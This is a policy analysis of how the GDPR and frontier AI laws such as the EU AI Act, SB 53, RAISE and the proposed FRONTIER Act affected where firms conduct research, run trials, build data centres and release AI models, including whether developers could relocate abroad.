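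Legal uncertainty could explain some of the change outside Europe. Until November 2018, regulators had not clarified when a foreign site counted as targeting people in the EU. An American site with a few European readers may have cut vendors because it feared that the law applied, rather than because running one version of the site was cheaper than running two. If so, it could bring the vendors back once its lawyers decided that it was exempt.

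Other websites made a separate version for Europeans. Johnson and colleagues found that sites exposed EU visitors to fewer vendors than they did visitors from elsewhere. A second version costs little because a website can estimate a visitor's location from the internet address and load different vendors accordingly. American browser makers had also found it cheap to produce a weaker version for export in the 1990s.

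Sites with a small share of European visitors made deeper cuts for those visitors than sites whose audience was mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the size of the fines may explain this. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue, so a site that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe could lose 80% of a year's European income. Such a site risks a large fine for little gain by tracking Europeans, but has no reason to stop tracking Americans.

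Firms extend their GDPR documents beyond Europe more readily than their GDPR practices. Many use the same privacy policy on their American and European websites so they don't have to write and maintain two. But a firm with one policy may still load more trackers for an American visitor than for a European one. The shift in AI research was also mainly European, which suggests that foreign firms selling in the EU redirected their research much less.

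### Which changes lasted

European firms stored 13% less data in the cloud than American firms in the first year of the GDPR and 26% less in the second. Demirer and colleagues extended the data by three quarters and found that the gap began to level off in late 2020 and early 2021, although the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law make those months harder to interpret.

Storage fell while enforcement was still weak, so fear of fines probably doesn't fully explain the drop. A firm that holds more data has more to secure and more to search when a customer asks for a copy, even if no regulator ever contacts it. Once the firm has redesigned its systems to collect less, reversing the change would cost money. A website, by contrast, can restore an advertising vendor with a few lines of code and immediately start earning more.

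The shift in German innovation lasted at least until 2020, but it may not be permanent. Blind and colleagues expect that radical projects could become less risky as courts clarify the law. If the incremental products were mostly compliance updates, their sales should also fade once customers have bought them.

Websites' use of privacy-related vendors, which include suppliers of consent notices, more than doubled during 2018. By December, European visitors were more likely to see a consent notice than before the GDPR, but the average site was again contacting as many outside companies as it had in May.

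## Whether the GDPR moved research, data centres and head offices

Direct evidence that the GDPR made firms relocate is much scarcer than direct evidence that it reduced the number of new apps or venture capital deals. Researchers can count apps and deals from public records, but few companies publish where they do each part of their work.

A firm that sells to Europeans cannot escape the GDPR by moving, but a company doing medical research can choose whose data it collects. If an American drug company tests a compound on patients in Brazil instead of Belgium, the GDPR does not apply to the trial. If the company is established in the EU, the law covers its use of data wherever the patients live, so it may need a foreign affiliate to run the trial.

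### Research spending by drug companies

*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) studied 390 drug and biotechnology companies that ranked among the top investors in research from 2013 to 2023. The regulated group had head offices in Europe, South Korea or Japan, which adopted strict privacy laws in 2018, 2020 and 2022 respectively. About 90% of the comparison group was American. Koski matched the two groups on their 2015 sales, profits and number of employees.

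| Years after the law | All companies | No foreign affiliates | Multinationals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8% | +11% | +4% |
| 1 | −10% | −23% | −4% |
| 2 | +2% | −29% | +17% |
| 3 | −24% | −43% | −18% |
| 4 | −39% | −63% | −27% |

(Research spending relative to the comparison group, converted from logarithmic estimates.)

For all companies together, only the falls in the third and fourth years are statistically significant. The fourth-year figure comes entirely from Europe, because the Korean and Japanese laws were too recent to have fourth-year data.

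The 39% fall is relative to American companies, so it could describe a European company that raised its spending by 10% while its American counterpart raised spending by 80%. Industry totals that Koski quotes suggest a much smaller gap. From 2010 to 2022, drug research spending grew by 68% in Europe and 85% in the United States. Had Europe matched American growth, it would have spent about €52 billion in 2022 instead of €47 billion, a shortfall of 9% after twelve years. These totals are grouped by where the money was spent and mostly reflect the largest companies, so they may differ from an average across companies. But Koski's estimate for large companies alone is still a 28% relative fall.

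The timing also counts against the GDPR explanation, since spending hardly changed until 2021, three years after the law took effect. Koski suggests that the GDPR became more burdensome in July 2020, when the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, which over 5,300 companies had used to send personal data to the United States. The pandemic is at least as good an explanation, since investors put record sums into American biotechnology in 2020 and 2021. Koski found no similar gap among makers of food, drinks, cars and general industrial goods. That makes a general European slump unlikely, but it does not rule out a boom confined to American biotechnology.

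The way companies were selected for the data may have widened the gap further. The source lists the 2,500 largest research spenders in the world and the 1,000 largest in the EU. An American company that cut its research could drop off the list while a European company of the same size stayed on it, so the American companies still in the data by 2022 would disproportionately be those that had grown. The same bias would apply to food and car makers, but their research budgets are probably steadier.

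The study uses each company's worldwide spending, so it cannot detect relocation. A Danish company that moved a laboratory to Boston would report the same total. Multinationals' spending fell less, and Koski infers that they protected their research by shifting some of it abroad. That is plausible, but multinationals also tend to be larger and can spread fixed compliance costs more widely. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 23% to 82% for companies without foreign affiliates and 10% to 41% for multinationals. The GDPR may well have reduced drug research, but this comparison cannot support an estimate as large as 39%.

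### Clinical trials

Koski cites figures showing that Europe's share of the world's commercial clinical trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, and also quotes an industry report that says the EU's share of trials fell from 25% to 19%. The GDPR took effect halfway through the decade from 2013 to 2023, so if the decline over those years was steady, half of it came before the regulation.

Europe's share of trials can also fall because other places run more of them. Europe could have run as many trials in 2023 as in 2013 and still dropped to 12% if the number elsewhere had slightly more than doubled. Some of the actual growth elsewhere was in China, where trials were attracted by faster permissions and new investment, neither of which was related to European privacy law. But growth elsewhere explains only part of the fall, because European trials also had about 60,000 fewer participants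 than in 2018.

Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022), in *Clinical trials are moving to countries with fewer data protections*, analysed 249,387 trials in the main American registry from 2011 to July 2021. After May 2018, early-phase trials increased significantly in countries without strict privacy laws. Industry-funded trials rose by 18% there and did not change in countries with such laws. The largest increases were in Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico, Hong Kong and Egypt.

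If trials had moved, their number in Europe should have fallen. The American registry shows no significant fall in any phase. In a larger registry kept by the World Health Organization, mid-stage trials fell in the group that included Europe, but late-stage trials fell everywhere.

That group is a problem because, as Martin and von Grafenstein point out, it combined EU members with non-EU countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate, and trial numbers dropped in those countries but only levelled off in the EU. The largest decreases were in Japan and South Korea, neither of which was subject to the GDPR. Yom-Tov and Ofran repeated their analysis without trials of Covid treatments, but this does not correct for other trials that the pandemic delayed.

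Kang and Kao's working paper *Data Privacy Regulation and Innovation* makes a better comparison, between drug companies that had relied heavily on European trial sites before the GDPR and companies that had not. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines* reports that the companies most reliant on those sites ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials, the mid-sized tests of whether a drug works. They used fewer sites in the EU, and their trials took longer and were less likely to finish.

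The effect appeared immediately, well before the pandemic, so the GDPR is a more likely cause here than in Koski's study. The result also suggests that companies cut some trials as well as moving others, because their total would not have fallen if they had only replaced Belgian sites with Brazilian ones. However, less exposed rivals may have taken on some of the abandoned work, in which case the 18% would overstate the loss to medicine as a whole.

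The exposed companies also formed fewer new research partnerships and worked slightly more with existing partners. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), the fall in collaboration was concentrated among young firms and varied little with firm size. A new partner's handling of patient data is a legal risk, and a young company has few existing partners to work with instead.

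Research that depends on sending data to the United States may have suffered most. According to Koski, the Cato Institute's *How Data Localization Restrictions Hurt Health Care* found that trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health fell by 47.5% in major EU countries, although total trial activity rose in both the EU and the United States. National laws can also reduce research. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a Finnish study in which the GDPR did not reduce research using medical registries, but a later Finnish law on reusing health data did.

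### Data centres

Privacy law can also draw activity in. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections the EU has not approved. A company unsure whether it may use a server in Virginia can rent one in Frankfurt instead.

*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tracks data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By 2024, 71 of these countries had transfer rules at least as strict as the GDPR's. After adopting such rules, countries gained an average of 0.68 extra data centres a year, an increase of 21%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 fewer a year to 2.6 more.

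The effect was clearer in countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers and so probably handle more personal data. These countries gained 1.3 data centres a year, a third more than before. That result is statistically significant on its own, but after a correction for the number of subgroups tested, it remains significant only when the researchers limit the influence of extreme values. Cryptocurrency mining centres, which do not process personal data, showed no increase, so a general building boom is a less likely explanation.

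The researchers also estimated that the consumer-facing countries added 79 megawatts of capacity a year. Dividing this by the extra sites gives about 59 megawatts each, compared with about 4 for a typical new site in those countries before the rules. Such a jump is hard to believe, and the capacity figures come from a separate database that records a site's latest size rather than its size when it opened.

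The results also depend on how the researchers used an AI model to grade the laws. A human reviewer agreed with the model on all 20 laws checked, but the model's grades differed in 14% of cases between the two most different versions of its instructions. In a January 2026 draft, which used different grades and more countries, Kässi and Lehdonvirta estimated a gain of 0.6 data centres a year in the consumer-facing group, less than half the later figure.

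An increase in data centres may seem to conflict with Demirer and colleagues' finding that European firms did less cloud computing after the GDPR. Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two with a model in which the law forces firms to do a minimum share of their computing at home:

average price = foreign price + (home price − foreign price) × home share

Data transfer rules are more likely to attract data centres to places where running them is fairly cheap. Suppose computing costs 10 per unit abroad and 12 at home, and a new rule raises the share that must be done at home from 20% to 50%. The average price rises from 10.4 to 11. If demand is inversely proportional to the square of the price, a firm that used 100 units now uses 89, but its computing at home rises from 20 units to 45. If the home price were 50 instead, the firm's total use would fall from 100 units to 36, and its computing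 at home from 20 to 18.

The study does not isolate the GDPR, because it averages EU members with countries that have even stricter rules, such as Russia and China. The GDPR lets data move freely within the EU, so it gives a firm a reason to use a data centre somewhere in Europe but not in every member state. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no sign that openings in one country reduced openings in neighbouring countries, but they did not test whether Europe gained data centres that would otherwise have opened in America. Johnson describes a separate study that found no effect of the GDPR on the physical connections between internet networks.

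### Choosing a lead regulator

The GDPR also gave international firms a reason to put a head office inside the EU. Each member state has its own data protection regulator, so a firm with customers across the EU could face more than two dozen. Under the "one-stop shop" rule, a firm deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU office. A firm with no EU office does not get this benefit.

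Johnson notes that firms may therefore prefer a country whose regulator they expect to be weak. This advantage is limited because regulators elsewhere can object to the lead regulator's draft decisions, and a board of all the national regulators settles disputes. But the lead regulator still runs the investigation, so a slow regulator can delay a penalty for years.

No study that Johnson reviews measures how many head offices the rule attracted or moved. Records of fines show where large firms are based, but not why. By September 2022, Spain had issued the most GDPR fines, but Luxembourg and Ireland had imposed about 70% of the total by value. Amazon, Meta and Google, which received the largest fines, have their European head offices in those two countries. But all three were there long before 2018, and low taxes are an obvious reason. In a 2008 survey, firms rated the regulators in Bulgaria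 and Greece as the most lenient, yet neither country became a centre for large technology companies. Leniency may have helped keep some firms in Dublin or Luxembourg, but it was probably not the main attraction.

### The research gap between Europe and America

European regulation as a whole seems to explain little of why the EU spends a smaller share of GDP on research and development than the United States. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) attribute only about 2% of the gap to regulatory stringency. They measured this share in 33 countries from 2005 to 2023.

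They first used a regression to estimate how research intensity varies with six national characteristics. A decomposition of this kind then calculates how much of the gap each characteristic accounts for:

share of gap = coefficient × (US level − EU level) ÷ gap in research intensity

Suppose the gap in research spending is 1% of GDP, and American venture capital is larger by 0.4% of GDP. If each extra 1% of GDP in venture capital goes with an extra 0.3% of GDP in research, venture capital accounts for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12% of GDP, or 12% of the gap.

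| Characteristic | Share of the EU-US gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Share of high-tech industry | 48% |
| Public spending on research | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market size and integration | 8% |
| Regulatory stringency | 1.7% (95% interval: −4.0% to 9.7%) |

The shares add up to 155%. Tomić and Dragičević attribute the excess to overlap between the characteristics, which means the method has not cleanly separated their effects. Public research spending is also part of total research spending, so the two would move together even if one had no influence on the other.

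The measure of regulation is a poor match for the debate about the GDPR because it is an OECD index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as state ownership and barriers to starting a business, not privacy law. The decomposition also counts only the direct effect of regulation. If the GDPR reduced American venture capital in Europe, as Jia and colleagues found, the decomposition would count the resulting loss of research under venture capital. If strict rules kept high-tech firms small, it would count the loss under industry composition.

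In Tomić and Dragičević's own figures, the gap was 0.82% of GDP in 2005 and averaged 0.80% in 2015–17, then rose to an average of 1.22% in 2019–22. European research intensity was still rising, but American research intensity rose much faster. This change around 2018 undermines Tomić and Dragičević's argument that the gap widened gradually, with no acceleration when the EU adopted major rules. It does not show that the GDPR was responsible, since an American technology boom would produce the same pattern.

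European patent applications for AI inventions have also been used to look for a brain drain. In 2022, European applicants filed the equivalent of about 98 patents invented in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 invented in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against researchers leaving, because the records give an inventor's current address, so a researcher who had moved from Paris to California would be counted as a US inventor.

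## Frontier AI rules and the threat to leave, 2023 to 2026

Like the GDPR, most of the first rules for frontier AI are at least partly sale-based, but they cover far fewer firms, the best known of which are American. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes from Europe and the United States. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they find. They differ much more in which developers they cover.

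### Who the rules cover

Most of the rules define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations its developer used to train it.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Models and developers covered | What makes the rule apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | In force since August 2025 | At least 10²³ operations | Placing the model on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | In force since August 2025 | At least 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the European AI Office | Placing the model on the EU market |
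| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Doing business in California |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Developing, deploying or operating the model in New York |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Not passed | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for developers with high revenue and spending | Operating in US interstate or foreign commerce |

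The EU's basic duties for developers are to write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. The copyright duty applies even if the developer copied all its training texts outside the EU. Developers in the higher tier must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

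The AI Act describes these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The Code requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Illinois kept the requirement in a similar law, SB 315.

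The American thresholds are ten times the EU's higher one. CSIS counts only three models above 10²⁶ operations, from OpenAI and xAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count of three must be too low, because it includes nothing from Google or Anthropic, and developers often keep their training figures secret. A law based on computing power therefore depends partly on developers honestly reporting whether their models exceed the threshold.

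Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three levels of duties. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ computing operations would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would need a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

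The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. States could no longer impose their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks, and much of SB 53 and RAISE would probably lapse as a result.

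Congress has moved slowly. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

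Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would make developers responsible for designing safe products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Reuters). It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee then published her own plan for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

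RAISE and the FRONTIER Act combine sale-based and site-based rules. A company that trained a model in New York and sold it only in Asia would fall under RAISE, and so would a company that trained in Texas and sold in New York. To avoid either law, a developer would have to stop both training and selling models in the jurisdiction it covers.

### Threats to leave and requests for rules

In May 2023, while the European Parliament was debating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant withdrawing its products from the EU market, since OpenAI developed its models in California. The company was also asking EU officials not to classify general-purpose models as "high-risk", so it had a reason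 to sound worried even if it didn't intend to leave.

The next warnings concerned California's SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and placed duties on the companies that rented computing power to them. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said the talk of moving headquarters was theatre.

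Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. His veto message mentioned how many leading AI companies were based in California, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. It is therefore unclear how much the warnings influenced him.

Whether OpenAI would stay in California became an issue again in 2025, when the state's attorney general was reviewing the company's plan to adopt a more conventional corporate structure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that executives had discussed leaving the state if the plan failed. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. In October the attorney general accepted a revised plan and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay. Both sides evidently found the possibility of a departure useful in bargaining.

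The same companies have also asked for regulation. CSIS notes that OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023, and Altman recommended it to the US Senate eight days before his remarks in London. In October 2026, Anthropic told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that posed a serious risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that Anthropic also wanted outside auditors working inside the leading companies. OpenAI supported the auditors and controls for shutting models down, but not the court orders.

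These requests deserve some of the same scepticism as the threats. Anthropic had also circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state AI laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes complaints that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because evaluators would not need a licence and the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. A large developer may prefer one national rule, even a fairly strict one, to many state rules. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) calls this a trade-off between fragmentation and regulatory arbitrage, which means using differences between countries' rules to avoid the strict ones.

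### Forecasts of a Brussels effect for AI

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread abroad. They thought the most likely case was large American technology firms applying the rules worldwide to their "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They wrote before ChatGPT appeared, when the draft AI Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models.

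Their idea of early forking suggests that the later duties most likely to spread beyond Europe are those that change how a developer trains a model, including safety tests that lead it to retrain. Complying only in Europe would then mean training a second model, at enormous cost. Duties are less likely to spread when a developer can meet them for Europe alone at little cost, such as by filing a form with the European AI Office or switching off a feature for European users.

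CSIS doubts that the similarity between American and European rules comes from a Brussels effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold of 10²⁶ operations before the EU finished its law, and many of the same researchers, companies and campaigners advised legislators on both continents. Even if governments did not copy EU law, developers might still apply its requirements to the models they sell elsewhere.

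### What could move

Some parts of an AI developer are much easier to move abroad than others. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the easiest, because a company could copy them to another country over the internet. Moving its legal seat would involve paperwork and a large tax bill, but none of the rules in the table depends on where a company is incorporated. Moving either would also leave most of the development work where it was.

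Staff are harder to move. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who doesn't want to move to Dubai can take a job at another laboratory nearby. A company can't move its data centres. It can ship the chips, but it then needs a building with enough power and cooling, and to train a large model it has to connect many thousands of chips in one place. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, but it gives no good estimate of how much of each developer's computing takes place there.

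AI firms and their investments are also concentrated in the United States. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) identified 1,246 firms worth more than $500 million that produce AI products, chips or related services. Nearly 700 were American, about 250 Chinese and 59 from the euro area. American AI firms made 64% of their investment deals at home, and AI firms from every other economy except China also invested heavily in the United States.

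The researchers then used a regression to find which characteristics were associated with having more AI firms. Among economies of the same size, those that spent an extra 1% of GDP on research had about 41% more firms on average, and those that scored ten points higher on a 100-point scale of venture capital received had about 20% more. These are correlations, and part of the link with venture capital may arise because successful firms attract investors. The study also did not test regulation separately, so it can't show that rules have no effect on location. It suggests that a country hoping to attract developers with light rules would also need research and investors, much as banks sent more money to countries with good legal protection for lenders.

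### What moving would cost

Published estimates of compliance costs for frontier AI laws are crude. In 2025 the economist Will Rinehart asked several language models how long a company would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. The answers ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or $220,000 to $560,000 at $200 an hour. These figures may leave out expensive safety tests, though leading developers already run many of them. A cautious assumption is that compliance costs $50 million a year, about 90 times the higher figure.

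Computing costs far more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on it in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and training. Suppose a rule applied only to training inside the United States, and a company of that size rented all its research and training capacity abroad to avoid it:

annual gain from moving = compliance cost saved − (computing budget × extra price abroad)

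If computing cost 1% more abroad, the extra $50 million would cancel the company's $50 million saving. If it cost 2% more, the company would lose $50 million a year, before paying for anyone to move. Developers' budgets have grown since 2024, so a smaller difference in price would now cancel the saving. If computing were substantially cheaper abroad, the company would have a reason to move there with or without the rule.

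Building its own data centre would cost the company much more. In 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, put the cost of one gigawatt of AI data centre capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion. If the company saved $50 million a year by moving, it would need a thousand years to recover the lower figure, although it could sell or lease what it left behind. The move could also delay its next model. If its revenue were $5 billion a year, losing one month's sales would cost it over $400 million, or more than eight years of savings.

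Under a sale-based rule, the company could avoid the rule only by ending its EU sales. If it earned 15% of its $5 billion revenue there, it would give up $750 million in sales to avoid $50 million in costs. It might still leave if it made almost no profit in Europe or feared a large fine. The AI Act's maximum fine for this company would be $150 million, or 3% of its revenue. A developer that earned only 2% of its revenue in the EU would therefore risk a fine larger than a year's sales there.

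These figures suggest that a reporting duty gives a large developer almost no reason to move. Writing a safety framework costs about the same however much computing power a company uses, and the company can release its model while it does the paperwork. The same fixed cost would be a bigger burden for smaller developers, which is presumably why SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue.

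A licence can cost much more because the developer has to wait for it. If a company with $5 billion in annual revenue depended on one new model for all its sales, a 90-day suspension would cost it about $1.2 billion. A developer that needs a licence to sell its model can launch in other countries first, as American drug companies did after 1962, without moving its researchers. But a developer that needs a licence to train has a reason to train somewhere else.

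A national ban on training frontier models would give developers a much stronger reason to leave. A developer that stayed would lose its main business, so it would be willing to pay up to roughly the value of that business to continue abroad. China's ban on Bitcoin mining gave miners the same motive, and they could truck their machines to another country. AI developers would have much more to move, and their government might not let them go.

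### Could the United States block a departure?

Redwood Research argues that the US government could, and probably would, stop a frontier developer from moving its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad to escape American control entirely. The president could tighten export controls to keep the chips in the country, and use the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and violations can lead to prison.

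A company could hardly leave the United States in secret, because smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand and a frontier developer would need millions. If it tried to replace its American chips, the US government could press chip manufacturers, which rely on American equipment and software, not to supply it. Major international banks would also refuse its business rather than lose access to the United States. Individual researchers could still leave with their own savings, but Redwood Research thinks they would struggle to compete without the company's weights, money and chips.

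The law is less certain than this suggests. The 1977 act requires an unusual threat from abroad, and a domestic company's decision to move is an odd example of one. The act also exempts information from its controls, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to stop the government from banning TikTok. A company could argue that model weights are information too. Redwood Research expects courts to read the president's powers broadly. It considers the later ruling against President Trump's tariffs different because that ruling concerned taxes.

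The US government has already restricted models as well as chips. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That makes it easier to believe that officials would act against a company trying to take its model weights abroad.

One objection is that the same government has allowed exports of advanced chips, including to China. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, while a developer's departure would bring the country almost nothing. Officials can also stop chip sales later, but they can't easily make a company come back. This political prediction is plausible, but no frontier developer has tested it by trying to leave.

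Gradual moves are a harder problem for the argument. A company that only wanted to avoid a rule on training would not need to escape American control entirely. It could keep its head office and investors in California, rent computing in the Gulf, and expand its London office. Each step would look like ordinary expansion, and the government might support some of them. A Biden administration rule would have required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States, but the government has since withdrawn it. Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but officials would have to decide when expansion had become departure.

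However, a gradual move would achieve little against a rule like the FRONTIER Act. The bill's full title covers both developing and deploying frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*), so a company that trained its models in Abu Dhabi and sold them to customers in Chicago would probably still have to comply. The argument also doesn't apply to moves within the United States, because export controls cannot stop a company from moving to Texas to avoid a Californian rule.

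Blocking departures from the United States would not affect developers that are already abroad, such as China's DeepSeek or France's Mistral, whose founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. If strict rules made American models late or expensive, some customers would switch to foreign ones, just as British companies borrowed more from foreign banks' branches when regulators tightened the rules for British banks. A sale-based rule limits this switching at home because it also covers foreign sellers, but only if their models are above the threshold. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although the research behind it cost much more. Training R1 took far fewer operations than SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, so the law would not cover it however widely it was used in California.

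## Where AI companies launched, withheld and moved their systems, 2023 to 2026

AI companies' actions since 2023 are better evidence of how they respond to rules than their threats to leave. They have delayed some products in Europe, withdrawn a few and trained some models in foreign data centres. Safety rules for frontier AI played little part in the best-known cases.

| Case | Main kind of law involved | What companies did |
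|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Privacy | Withdrew it for four weeks |
| Meta's image-reading models in the EU, from 2024 | Privacy | Withheld them |
| Apple's AI features on EU iPhones, 2024–25 | Competition | Launched them five months after the US |
| OpenEvidence in the EU and UK, April 2026 | The AI Act "among other rules", according to the company | Withdrew it |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | National security | Withdrew them for all users |
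| Chinese developers' training, to 2026 | National security | Rented computing outside China |

### Late and missing releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or never arrived. The figure for the UK was 7%.

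Those percentages amount to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the dataset's 68 cases seem to count the two markets separately. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The 375 releases could each have been delayed in either market, and regulation was the main cause of a delay in about 7.5% of those 750 possible cases.

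The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each case, and they call the results tentative. A company that launches late because its product isn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator, for the same reason it may threaten to leave. But even if a quarter of the 56 cases attributed to regulation had other causes, regulation would still account for 42 of the 68.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text products. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had caused a delay.

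Europeans rarely had to wait for the most capable model. GovAI checked when each market got the model that then ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The UK never had to wait, and the EU waited only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late in 2024. European developers could still build products on that model from the day of its American launch.

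Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the gap between 11% and 7% cannot come mainly from the wording of the law. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models. Meta's experience fits that explanation. In June 2024 it paused plans to train on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users in the EU and UK after regulators raised concerns. It resumed in the UK that September, but not in the EU until the following spring.

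The gap may understate the effect of EU enforcement, because some companies launch products across Europe all at once. A company worried about regulators in Dublin or Rome may hold a product back from the UK too, and the delay then appears in the British figure.

### Why Meta withheld more than its rivals

Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. It was unusually exposed to both of the main problems GovAI identified, because it wanted to train on social network users' posts and was adding image recognition to models that anyone could download. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming image-reading models in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred EU residents and companies from using those models.

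Meta seems to have withheld models from the EU because of privacy law rather than safety rules. In July 2024 it released its largest text model, Llama 3.1 405B, in the EU, although training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The image-reading models it withheld two months later were much smaller.

Meta has also withheld a feature from some US states. In 2024 it began testing facial recognition to fight scams and help people recover their accounts. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, reports that Meta excluded the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois from tests of facial recognition for verifying identity. Texas and Illinois both have laws on biometric data, and Meta had settled claims under them for $1.4 billion in Texas and $650 million in Illinois. Meta could withhold the feature from Texans without moving any engineers out of the state.

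### Competition law and the AI Act

In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The law requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own, which Apple said could weaken users' security. It covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. European Mac users could use the features in American English from October 2024, while iPhone users had to wait until spring 2025. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to both devices, so they cannot easily explain the difference. Apple may have exaggerated how much the Digital Markets Act required, but that law was probably the reason for the delay.

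Taylor Wessing links a delay by OpenAI in 2024 to the AI Act. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025, so if the Act did cause the delay, OpenAI was reacting to rules that did not yet apply.

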